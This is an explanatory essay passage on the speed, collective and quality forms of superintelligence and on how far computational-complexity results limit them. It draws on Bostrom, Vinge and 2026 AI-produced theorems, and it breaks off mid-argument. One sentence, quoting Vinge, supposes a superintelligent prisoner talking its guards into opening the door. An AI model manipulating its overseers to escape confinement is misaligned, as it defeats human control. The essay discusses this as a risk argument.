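# Speed, collective and quality superintelligence under the limits of computational complexity

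## What are the three forms of superintelligence, and what is a hardness result?

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many general domains. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word its current meaning in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about what might happen if people build one. Computational complexity theory is the branch of mathematics about how much computation a problem requires, whatever program or machine is used. Its best-known results show that some problems have no fast method of solution, and that many others have none unless a widely trusted conjecture is false.

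Many warnings about AI assume that a machine slightly better than its designers at designing machines could build a better one, which could build a better one again, until humans had lost control of the process. One objection is that the problems along that path may be hard in the mathematicians' sense, so greater intelligence might achieve much less than the warnings suppose. To judge this objection, one has to know which meanings of "greater intelligence" and "hard" are intended, since each term has several.

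### Faster, more numerous, better

*Superintelligence 5*, the notes of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, compares intelligence to baking. A better baker may bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better cakes. These correspond roughly to speed, collective and quality superintelligence, the three forms in Bostrom's third chapter.

A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", where "much" means several orders of magnitude. Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation, a software copy of a human brain, running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. (Four years contain about 35,000 hours, and a ten-thousandth of that is three and a half hours.) At a million times human speed, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.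 But the original person could have reached any of its thoughts, given enough time.

A collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller intellects whose combined performance across many general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". Bostrom imagines a planet called MegaEarth, which has our present tools for communication and coordination but a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a scientist of Newton's or Einstein's calibre, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once.

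Bostrom measures collective superintelligence against the best collectives of the early twenty-first century rather than against one person. This is a much higher bar. Any aircraft manufacturer already outperforms an individual, since no one can design and build an airliner alone, but even a fifty per cent rise in world population would fall far short of Bostrom's standard. The standard makes the term a little imprecise, because whether a group qualifies depends on the date chosen for comparison. Bostrom grants that humanity today might approach superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene. For AI, though, the comparison with present-day collectives seems right, because if millions of copies of a capable program ever work together, they will be competing with everything that humans can organise rather than with a lone expert.

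The last form, quality superintelligence, is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". It is also the vaguest, since nobody has met such a mind. Bostrom describes it as exceeding our intelligence by at least as much as ours exceeds that of chimpanzees, dolphins and elephants. Speed and numbers do not explain the gap between humans and other animals. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power than we do, and ants live in large, well-ordered societies, yet none of them has complex language. People with congenital amusia cannot recognise or hum a simple tune, though the rest of their thinking works normally. Bostrom suggests that all humans may lack other talents in the same way, and that a mind which had them would gain enormously. He adds that any of the three forms could in time build the other two, though their direct abilities differ.

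These distinctions refine an older idea. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities" of any man, however clever. His definition doesn't specify in what way the machine surpasses us. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes the definition along with Good's inference that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

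Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-equivalent mind running at a higher clock speed. "Strong superhumanity" involves more than speed. To illustrate the difference, Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life. He thought even weak superhumanity could be dangerous, because a prisoner who could think a million times faster than the guards would sooner or later talk them into opening the door.

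### How hard is a delivery route?

Suppose a van has to visit *n* cities and return to its starting point, and the driver wants the shortest round trip. Computer scientists call this the travelling salesman problem, and *n* is its input size. Complexity theorists care more about how the number of computational steps grows with *n* than about how long one particular trip takes to plan.

The obvious method is to try every route. There are (*n* − 1)!/2 of them, where (*n* − 1)! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *n* − 1, halved because a route and its reverse have the same length. A cleverer method goes back to Richard Bellman and to Michael Held and Richard Karp in the early 1960s. *Travelling Salesman via dynamic programming* (Bortin, 2026) derives it in a form that a computer can check. For each subset of the cities, and each city where the van might end up, the method records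 the shortest way to cover that subset. It builds the records for large subsets from those for smaller ones. A set of *n* cities has 2ⁿ subsets, and the method takes roughly *n*² × 2ⁿ steps.

The table gives the time each method needs on a machine that performs a billion steps a second. It counts each complete route as a single step, which understates the first method's time. The last column shows, for comparison only, a hypothetical method that takes *n*³ steps. No method like it is known for this problem.

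| Cities | Every route | Subsets, *n*² × 2ⁿ | Imaginary, *n*³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 milliseconds | 0.1 milliseconds | 1 microsecond |
| 20 | 2 years | 0.4 seconds | 8 microseconds |
| 40 | 3 × 10²⁹ years | 20 days | 64 microseconds |
| 60 | 2 × 10⁶³ years | 130,000 years | 0.2 milliseconds |

The cleverer method is a huge improvement but still becomes impractical as cities are added. If a method takes *n*³ steps, doubling the number of cities always multiplies the work by eight, whereas if it takes 2ⁿ steps, adding a single city doubles the work. Theorists' main distinction is between these two kinds of growth. They count a method as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that some fixed power of *n* bounds its number of steps. The distinction is crude, since a method that took *n*¹⁰⁰ steps would be useless, but it has proved a good guide.

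P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some method solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has evidence that can be checked in polynomial time. The van's problem becomes a yes-or-no question if we ask whether there is a round trip shorter than 1,000 kilometres. This question is in NP because any such route proves that the answer is "yes", and checking its length takes *n* additions. A "no" has no obvious short proof, which is also why it is much easier to check that a route is short than that it is the shortest.

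The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose answers are easy to check (the class NP) also has answers that are easy to find (the class P). Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, notes that most researchers believe the two classes differ, but that nobody has proved it since the question was posed in 1971.

A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. To prove this, researchers show that a quick procedure can translate any instance of any NP problem into an instance of the problem in question. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard because any NP problem can be turned into a map of cities whose best route reveals the original answer. A polynomial-time method for finding the best route would therefore give polynomial-time methods for scheduling, circuit layout, finding mathematical proofs of reasonable length, and thousands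 of other problems, and would prove that P = NP. If P ≠ NP, no such method exists, so even a superintelligence could not find one.

The theorem rules out a method that is fast on every map, but it leaves open how many maps are difficult. It therefore doesn't by itself set a ceiling on intelligence, though critics of AI risk have sometimes read it that way. In 2006, the exact solver Concorde settled a circuit-design instance with 85,900 points, far more than any instance in the table. Concorde begins with a simplified problem in which the "route" may split into separate loops, then adds rules that forbid the loops as they appear. There are exponentially many possible rules, but a modest number is usually enough. *TSP instances that require exponentially many subtour elimination constraints* (Vercesi and Buchanan, 2026) deliberately constructs pathological maps on which an exponential number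 of rules is unavoidable and Concorde's solving time grows exponentially.

A claim about the average case requires an assumption about how the inputs arise, for instance that cities are scattered at random over a square. A problem that is hard in the worst case may be easy on average under one such assumption and hard under another. NP-hardness alone does not determine whether the inputs that a delivery company or an AI system faces will be easy or hard.

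The driver may also accept a route that is good but not the best. In 1976 Nicos Christofides and, independently, Anatoliy Serdyukov found a polynomial-time method whose route is never more than 1.5 times as long as the best one, provided that going straight from one city to another is never longer than a detour through a third. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) write in *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* that some people thought 1.5 was the true limit and that researchers tried to prove it. Then in 2020 Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan lowered the factor by about 10⁻³⁶. Gupta, Sohrabi and Tuncel (2026) report in *Approximating graphic TSP by b-matchings* that the improvement is now about 10⁻³⁴ and that guaranteeing a factor better than 123/122 is NP-hard.

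So if the best route is 100 kilometres long, the known polynomial-time methods guarantee one of about 150. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee less than 100.8, so the proven obstacle covers only the last 0.8 per cent. Nobody knows what is possible in between. Klein's guess, according to Fortnow and Gasarch, is 4/3 of the best length, or about 133 kilometres.

### Theorems, conditional theorems and conjectures

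A hardness result is a theorem, or a conditional theorem, that a problem cannot be solved within a stated amount of computation. Whether a result is conditional matters because people often cite results of very different standing as if they were all certain.

Some lower bounds are proved outright. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes a recent example. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic, followed later the same day by OpenAI, proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. The theorem concerns the permanent, a number computed from a square grid of numbers by a formula much like the determinant's. Computing the determinant takes only polynomially many additions and multiplications, but computing the permanent takes more than any polynomial number. The proof relies on no unproven assumption, so no future discovery can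 remove this bound, though it applies only to computations built from additions and multiplications.

The limits on the van are different because they have been proved only on the assumption that P ≠ NP. If P = NP, some polynomial-time method finds the shortest route, and the 123/122 bound is false too.

P ≠ NP is itself a conjecture. Aaronson, one of the best-known researchers in the field, thinks it is 96 per cent likely to be true. He lowered his estimate from 97 to 95 per cent in the autumn of 2026, then raised it by a point after the result on the permanent.

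He went down because a related conjecture was refuted. In 3-SAT the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for *n* variables satisfies a long list of conditions, each involving three of them. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that every method for 3-SAT needs time that is truly exponential in *n*, and a large body of conditional theorems assumed it. In October 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose running time grows more slowly than any true exponential. Every hardness result that rests on the hypothesis has therefore lost its support. The refutation does not show that P = NP, because a running time can grow more slowly than any true exponential and still faster than any polynomial.

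In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated the input size at which OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithms stop being a plain search through all the possibilities. The better of the two needs an input with at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which no computer could ever store, so 3-SAT has hardly become easier for anyone. Growth rates describe what happens as inputs grow without end, and a change in them may leave every input that anyone will meet as difficult as before. For the same reason, a hardness theorem about growth does not necessarily mean that a particular problem is hard at the size at which it comes up.

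Conjectures can also be proved. Many claims about the best possible approximations depended on the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot put forward in 2002. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a proof of it from September 2026, along with direct proofs of some of its consequences. One of these concerns choosing the fewest junctions in a road network so that every road has a chosen junction on at least one end. A simple method never picks more than twice the minimum, and guaranteeing any fixed factor below two is now known to be NP-hard. That limit now depends on one unproved conjecture instead of two.

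### How the two subjects met

The argument that computational complexity should calm fears of AI dates back to at least August 2005, when Phil Goetz made it on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence and its dangers. As the replies quote him, he held that more intelligent thinking comes from adding layers of abstraction or more knowledge, and that either addition makes the computation needed for reasoning grow exponentially with the number of things one reasons about. He concluded that an AI limited to a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power available to a human would not outthink us, or would do so only very slowly. Another member, Chris Paget, objected that nobody knew whether the brain uses even one per cent of its theoretical power, so a program able to optimise itself might manage on far less.

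In *Re: Complexity tells us to maybe not fear UFAI* ("UFAI" is short for unfriendly AI), Särelä (2005) agreed that many interesting problems are NP-hard and that an AI would have no way around the limits on how fast things can be computed. But he also saw a gap in Goetz's plan, because taking away computing power "does not really help that much" if the problems that matter have good approximation methods.

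Särelä then turned to a separate argument, about pace. People on the list expected an AI to design hardware twice as fast as its own, then use that hardware to design the next generation in half the time. If the first round takes a year, the next takes six months, then three, and infinitely many rounds fit into two years. This assumes that each generation is no harder to design than the one before. If the difficulty also doubles every time, each round takes a year, and the result is ordinary exponential growth. If it more than doubles, the rounds get longer. Särelä thought the history of chips was a reason for caution, since capacity had doubled about every two years while the human and computer effort put into each generation had also grown exponentially.

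The objection came up again on the forum LessWrong. One commenter pointed out that circuit design and memory management involve variants of two NP-hard problems, the travelling salesman problem and graph colouring, so an AI's attempts to improve itself might quickly meet diminishing returns. The commenter conceded that almost all the relevant limits were conjectural, and offered the point as a reason for more research rather than a refutation of runaway self-improvement. In 2014 Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, brought the idea to a wider public in a series of essays. He argued that the difficulty of designing a smarter mind may rise faster than the intelligence available to do it, and put the argument into a simple growth model.

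These objections concern different things. Goetz was arguing about better thinking, but his remedy was to ration computing power, which an AI would need to think faster or run more copies of itself. Särelä's second argument and Naam's were about how quickly improvement can go, and neither would stop a machine that had already reached human level from running a thousand times faster than its makers. An NP-hardness theorem is about worst cases and growing inputs, not minds or machines. So before asking whether complexity limits superintelligence, we have to ask whether each limit affects speed, collective or quality superintelligence.

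## Which limits on computation are proved, and which are only assumed?

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a 3 December post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow writes that he believes P ≠ NP and that neither people nor machines will prove it in his lifetime. He would be happy to be wrong about either.

By then AI systems had settled several related questions. Some answers are new limits, which hold for any solver, however intelligent. Others showed that a limit researchers had relied on for decades does not exist.

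### P versus NP at the end of 2026

Fortnow's example of a hard task is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300. To prove that P ≠ NP, someone would have to show that every efficient program fails at such a task, including every neural network with every setting of its weights. Fortnow sees no good way to prove this. He had written in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that OpenAI's release of 6 October, which solved 372 open problems, brought P versus NP no closer, and that the AI had solved fewer than a tenth of the problems it was given.

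Aaronson expects an answer much sooner. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he wrote on 25 November that he felt "in my bones", for the first time, that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. He is now 96 per cent confident that P ≠ NP, a change of only a point or two during the autumn, even though, as he explains, researchers had long regarded the theorem on the permanent as a warm-up for proving it. Such a small change seems right, because neither that theorem nor the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows what polynomial-time programs can do with an NP-hard problem.

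One of Fortnow's readers, Patrick, objected to his confidence that no proof is coming. Patrick argued that AI may soon do hundreds of years' worth of mathematical research in months, so anyone sure that it will fail should be equally sure that human mathematicians would fail for centuries. Proving Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres also required ruling out infinitely many arrangements, and people eventually did it. The objection is good because Fortnow's argument shows that nobody has a promising approach today, and that can change quickly. On 24 November, OpenAI published a lower bound above *n*² for matrix multiplication, a result Aaronson had never expected to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

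The P versus NP question may matter less for superintelligence than its fame suggests. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use. P could also differ from NP while existing solvers and neural networks work well on the problems people care about. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) quotes the cryptographer Nicky Mouha as saying that if P = NP, almost all cryptography becomes breakable in theory but not necessarily in practice.

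### What the new theorems rule out

The strictest limits concern problems that no program can solve at any speed, so they would apply even to a mind a billion times faster than ours. In the best-known example, Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) lists a new result from OpenAI's October release, that no program can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers and fractions. This theorem rules out only a single method for all equations, and a clever argument may still settle any particular one.

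The unique games theorem, from the same release, covers much more of everyday optimisation. It concerns a network of points, each of which must receive one of *k* colours. Every link has a rule that pairs off the colours, so the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find by choosing a colour for one point, following the links, and trying another colour if two rules clash. The problem becomes harder when no colouring obeys every rule. Khot conjectured that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard even to distinguish networks in which some colouring obeys 99 per cent of the rules from networks in which none obeys more than 1 per cent. He conjectured the same for percentages as close to 100 and 0 as one likes.

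Other researchers had already worked out the consequence, which is that for a large family of problems, no polynomial-time method can give a better guarantee than a general technique called semidefinite programming, unless P = NP. The technique replaces each yes-or-no choice with an arrow that may point in any direction, solves this easier problem, and then rounds the arrows back to yes or no. Suppose we want to divide people into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible are separated. Tossing a coin for each person separates half the pairs on average. In the 1990s Michel Goemans and David Williamson used semidefinite programming to guarantee about 87.8 per cent of the best possible number. If the best division separates 1,000 pairs, their method is guaranteed to separate about 878, and guaranteeing 880 is now known to be NP-hard.

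If P ≠ NP, this limit applies to every kind of program, but only to guarantees that hold for all inputs. It doesn't rule out reaching the 878, which matters to anyone who can accept a good approximation. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz noted that OpenAI had also proved the optimal hardness results for the team problem and its relatives without using unique games, so these limits don't depend on a single proof.

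The theorem on the permanent, VP ≠ VNP, needs no such assumption but covers only arithmetic circuits. Such a circuit is a fixed list of additions and multiplications that can reuse earlier results. Unlike an ordinary program, it cannot read a number's digits and choose its next step based on them. Anthropic proved that an arithmetic circuit for the permanent of an *n*-by-*n* grid needs at least exp(Ω(log^{4/3} *n*)) operations, where the Ω hides a constant factor in the exponent. OpenAI's version has 5/4 in place of 4/3.

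If we ignore the constant and use base-2 logarithms, Anthropic's bound is *n* raised to the power (log *n*)^{1/3}. That power grows with *n*, so the bound eventually overtakes *n*¹⁰, *n*¹⁰⁰ and every other polynomial. But the power grows very slowly. It is about 2.7 for a grid with a million rows, and it reaches 10 only when the grid has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations, far more than the bound proves necessary. The bound also depends on the kind of arithmetic. In a number system where 1 + 1 = 0, adding and subtracting are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant, which is easy to compute.

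VP ≠ VNP is not most of a proof that P ≠ NP, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Arithmetic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary circuits, which work on bits. One can test whether an arithmetic circuit ever gives anything but zero by feeding it random numbers, because a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere is rarely zero at a random point. The corresponding question for a very simple circuit of ANDs and ORs is already NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and NP-hard. The theorem does not imply the direct counterpart of VP ≠ VNP for ordinary circuits, and even that counterpart would be weaker than the claim that some NP problems need circuits larger than any polynomial.

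The most concrete limit of the year is on matrix multiplication. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers by the school method takes *n*³ multiplications. In October, OpenAI found a method whose exponent is 2.25, and in November it proved that no arithmetic circuit has a lower one, even if it may also subtract and divide. *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Gasarch, Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the exact bound as at least *n*^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. This bound has no hidden constant, so we can calculate it for a given size. For two grids with 10,000 rows, the school method needs a trillion multiplications and any method needs at least 500 million multiplications or divisions, so the theorem allows an improvement of up to 2,000 times. The exponent doesn't tell us whether any method comes close to 500 million at that size.

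No comparable bound exists for circuits that work on bits, though Gasarch reports that most people would bet on one. The answer was also not what the field had expected. Over the years, Aaronson had heard many colleagues say with great confidence that the exponent was 2, which would have made the task easier than it is. He doubted them only because he had seen no strong argument for 2.

Quantum computers would not let a superintelligence solve hard problems by trying every solution at once, as Aaronson has long warned in the heading of his blog. In 2009 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made a conjecture that implies a more specific limit, and the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the conjecture in November 2026. This limit applies to the query model, which counts only how often an algorithm reads its input.

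Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains how the limit follows. If a quantum algorithm looks at its input *T* times, the probability that it answers "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2*T* in the input bits. The new theorem guarantees that, unless such a polynomial is nearly constant, at least one bit has a sizeable influence on its value. A conventional computer can read that bit, simplify the polynomial, and look for the next influential bit. When none remains, the answer hardly depends on the unread bits, so the computer can predict the answer after reading only polynomially more bits than the quantum algorithm did.

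For yes-or-no questions about random inputs, a quantum computer never reduces the amount of input that must be read by more than a polynomial factor, as most experts already believed. This theorem does not affect Shor's quantum algorithm for factoring, whose input has a regular pattern, or the simulation of physics and chemistry. Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry showed in 2022 that exponential savings are possible even on random inputs if the task is to find something rather than to answer yes or no.

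### A standard assumption that was false

OpenAI's claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis rests on an algorithm that is said to solve 3-SAT with *n* variables in 2^O(*n* log log *n*/√log *n*) steps. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's algorithms with a puzzle about three switches. Switch 1 or 2 must be on, and switch 2 or 3 must be on. Five of the eight settings obey both rules. We want to find that number without trying every setting, but the rules share switch 2, so we can't count the two parts separately.

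The algorithm adds a dial, *T*, that gradually changes the second rule. The rule uses switch 2 at *T* = 0, switch 3 at *T* = 1, and a blend of the two in between. The count then follows the straight line 5 − 2*T*. At *T* = 1 the puzzle splits into two separate parts with three and one good settings, so the count is 3 × 1 = 3. Following the line back from there, with its slope of −2, gives 5 at *T* = 0. A large formula produces a more complicated curve, which the algorithm has to calculate at several values of *T* where the formula nearly splits into separate parts. This saves time because many small counts take less time than one big one.

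The time saved depends on the constant hidden by the O in the running time, which OpenAI doesn't state. If the constant is 1 and the logarithms are base 2, a formula with 2²⁰ variables (about a million) has log *n* = 20 and log log *n* ≈ 4.32. Dividing 4.32 by √20 ≈ 4.47 gives 0.97, so the new method takes about 2^(0.97*n*) steps. That is about 2^1,013,000 steps, compared with 2^1,048,576 for trying every setting. The table compares the new method with a randomised method from the 1990s by Ramamohan Paturi and colleagues, which solves 3-SAT in about 1.308ⁿ steps, or 2^(0.39*n*).

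| Variables | Every setting | 1990s method | New method, constant 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁶ | 1.00*n* | 0.39*n* | 1.00*n* |
| 2²⁰ | 1.00*n* | 0.39*n* | 0.97*n* |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 1.00*n* | 0.39*n* | 0.66*n* |
| 2⁵⁵⁵ | 1.00*n* | 0.39*n* | 0.39*n* |

*Each entry is the power of 2 that gives the number of steps.*

No computer could store a formula with 2¹⁰⁰ variables, so there is no practical gain. A constant of 1 is also optimistic. Using natural logarithms, as OpenAI does, Dias and Lima calculate that the break-even point with plain search would be about 10³² variables for a constant of 2 and about 10¹²⁶ for a constant of 3. Like Szeider, they find that OpenAI's proof guarantees no saving at any size a computer could store, at least for formulas with at most a few clauses per variable.

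Engineers solve such problems with programs that rely on conflict-driven clause learning, which records the reason for each dead end to avoid similar ones. These programs are often fast on industrial problems, although no theorem guarantees that they will be. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that the new algorithm will never beat them.

The refutation does not extend to every NP-hard problem. Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that it gives no improvement for the travelling salesman problem, where the best methods still take roughly 2ⁿ steps for n cities. Translating the problem into a 3-SAT formula would lose the speedup, because the formula would have far more variables than there are cities. He adds that the conclusions of theorems that assumed the hypothesis may still be true.

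Many of those conclusions also survive in a slightly weaker form. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) return to a hypothesis that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. For 3-SAT, it rules out any method that takes 2 to the power *n*^0.99 steps, or 2 to the power of *n* raised to any other fixed power below 1. OpenAI's algorithm is too slow to contradict this. The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) implied that colouring a network with three colours, so that linked points differ, takes truly exponential time. The 1990 hypothesis still rules out a method that takes 2 to the power *n*^0.99 steps, which for 10,000 points is about 2⁹¹²⁰, still far too many to run.

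Two more assumptions proved false in October, also by tiny margins. They concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three of *n* given numbers add up to zero, and APSP, the problem of finding the shortest routes between all pairs of *n* places. Researchers believed that no method could improve on the textbook running times, which grow as *n*² for 3SUM and *n*³ for APSP. Anthropic found faster methods, and *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Williams, 2026) gives the new exponents as 1.9992 and 2.9995. If the constant factors were no worse than before, the new methods would save 1.6 per cent of the work on a billion numbers and 0.7 per cent on a million places. Halving the work on 3SUM would require about 10³⁷⁶ numbers.

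### Weaknesses in cryptography

Encryption depends on a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. A code is useless if only a few of its keys are hard to break, so its designers need a problem that is hard for typical keys, not just in the worst case. The codes that protect most internet traffic use problems about whole numbers and curves that nobody has shown to be NP-hard. These codes could all be weak even if P ≠ NP.

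*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December the US National Security Agency and two other government offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies did not identify the affected systems and are not publishing their methods.

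The two companies say the findings do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, a newer set of codes that rely on different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. NIST (2026), the agency that issues the standards, said on 3 December that it remained confident in them but urged organisations to adopt them much faster. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but are aiming instead for the first half of 2027.

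### How much weight a limit can bear

A theorem holds for every mind. No superintelligence will find an arithmetic circuit that multiplies matrices with fewer than *n*^2.25/2 multiplications and divisions, just as none will find a largest prime number. But a hardness theorem limits what a superintelligence can achieve only if the machine needs a solution as good as the one the theorem shows is hard to find, on inputs as hard as the worst cases, at sizes where the growth rate matters, and by a method the theorem covers. Whether these conditions hold depends on the world and on what the machine is trying to do, so they need evidence that a proof in complexity theory doesn't supply.

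With a conjecture, we also have to ask why people believe it. Fortnow's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) named the Unique Games Conjecture and a stronger form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis as assumptions that nobody could be completely sure of, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove soon. A decade later, AI had proved the first and refuted the second. Gasarch's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) includes a note he had written two years earlier, in which he endorsed the assumptions about 3SUM, shortest paths and 3-SAT. All three turned out to be false, and he gave himself a score of one out of four, counting unique games.

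The main evidence for the three failed assumptions was that many able people had looked for a faster method and not found one. Their failure is evidence about human ability as well as about the problems, so it gives much less support to predictions about what a far more intelligent searcher would find. An argument that complexity will hold back a superintelligence is partly circular if its only evidence is that humans have failed to find faster methods.

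Gasarch points out in his note that P ≠ NP is better supported than the conjectures about 3SUM and shortest routes, because a fast method for 3-SAT would give one for every problem in NP. Every failed attempt to find a fast method for any of the thousands of NP-hard problems is therefore evidence for P ≠ NP. Gasarch could count only 15 to 20 problems equivalent to 3SUM, and about as many equivalent to shortest routes.

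How the assumptions failed also matters. Someone who used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to predict that AI would not find a fast way to solve every large 3-SAT formula would have relied on a false hypothesis, but the prediction would have held so far. It is safer for a critic to rely on a weaker assumption that leaves a margin for error, such as the one from 1990. But other failures may do more harm. The weaknesses in cryptography were serious enough that two companies moved up the replacement of their own systems by years.

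Aaronson's estimate of a 96 per cent probability that P ≠ NP seems reasonable. It must be less likely, perhaps much less likely, that P ≠ NP puts a low ceiling on superintelligence, because that conclusion also depends on all the claims a critic would have to add to a theorem.

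## What do more speed and more copies buy on a hard problem, and why might that not matter?

A mind running a million times faster than ours can carry out a million times as many steps in an hour as one of us. So can a million copies of a mind at our speed, if the task can be split among them, which is true of only some tasks. How much larger a problem they can solve with the extra steps depends on how quickly the number of steps required grows with the size of the problem.

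### A million times more computation

Suppose a machine has time for *C* steps. If a problem of size *n* takes *n*ᵏ steps, the largest one the machine can solve has size *C*^(1/*k*), and running *s* times as many steps multiplies that size by *s*^(1/*k*). If the problem takes 2ⁿ steps, the largest size is log₂ *C*, and running *s* times as many steps only adds log₂ *s* to it.

| Steps needed | Effect of *s* times more computation on the size | Effect when *s* = 1,000,000 |
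|---|---|---|
| *n* | multiplies it by *s* | 1,000,000 times as large |
| *n*² | multiplies it by *s*^(1/2) | 1,000 times as large |
| *n*^(9/4) | multiplies it by *s*^(4/9) | 464 times as large |
| *n*³ | multiplies it by *s*^(1/3) | 100 times as large |
| 2ⁿ | adds log₂ *s* | larger by 20 |

The new exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, so a million times more computation would let us multiply matrices with 464 times as many rows, ignoring constant factors. On a problem that takes 2ⁿ steps, the same increase would raise the largest size we can solve from 50 to 70, or from 1,000 to 1,020.

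Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year if recent trends continue. Over ten years, the cost would fall by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million, so a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost just under a thousand dollars. Better hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.5 a year, or about 58 over the decade. The rest would come from programs that do the same job in fewer steps. If a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ steps, each fourfold saving adds two to the largest size we can afford to solve, so ten years of savings would add 20.

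In the delivery van example, a better method helps far more than a faster machine. A machine that performs a billion steps a second can try every route for 20 cities in two years. A machine a million times faster could manage 24 cities in the same time. The subset method that Bellman, Held and Karp developed in the early 1960s handles 44 cities in two years on the original machine.

The same comparison works for exponential growth in general. Replacing a method that takes 2ⁿ steps with one that takes 1.3ⁿ multiplies the largest solvable size by log 2 / log 1.3, or about 2.64. (The 1990s method for 3-SAT was nearly this good.) The number of steps that used to solve size 50 now solves size 132. Reaching 132 with the old method would require a machine about 5 × 10²⁴ times faster, which would take 41 years if computing costs fell fourfold every year. With both the better method and the million-fold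 speedup, we would reach 185. The speedup then adds 53 units of size instead of 20, because each added unit multiplies the number of steps by 1.3 instead of 2.

Complexity limits speed and collective superintelligence too, although one might take the hardness results to constrain mainly the quality form. On exponentially hard problems, more speed and more copies help much less than a better method, which is what we would hope to get from a better mind. If a theorem shows that no better method exists, the better mind is stuck as well. But if each extra unit of problem size doubles the work, a million times more speed or a million copies still only extends the largest solvable problem by about 20 units.

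Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* seems too optimistic about how much more computing power helps on hard problems. Branwen argues that thousands or millions of times more computing power can overcome steep growth in difficulty, and that an agent able to double the size of the problems it solves has more than a slight advantage. This is right about a problem that takes *n*² steps, where doubling the size quadruples the number of steps. But if a problem takes 2ⁿ steps, going from size 50 to size 100 multiplies the number of steps by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, which is more than any foreseeable number of copies could handle.

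The 2ⁿ in these calculations is the running time of a method, not a proven minimum for any of the problems mentioned. Someone may still find a better method, as happened with 3-SAT, and that would undermine a supposed limit more than a faster machine would.

### The same problems, sooner and more often

With a million times more computation, we can solve a problem of fixed size a million times sooner, or solve a million problems like it in the same time, whether the number of steps grows as *n*² or as 2ⁿ. The subset method, which takes 20 days for 40 cities, would take less than two seconds on a machine a million times faster. For a company with 40 stops to make, it doesn't matter that the problem is still NP-hard.

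A lot of valuable work consists of solving more problems of the usual size, not larger ones. A hospital with a backlog of scans, for example, wants someone to read a thousand more ordinary scans. Similarly, people keep contracts, lectures, bug reports and business plans short enough for other people to work with.

This suggests an argument that survives the arithmetic:

1. People already do the work in question, in a realistic time and with the limited resources of a brain.
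2. Some machine can do the same work about as well.
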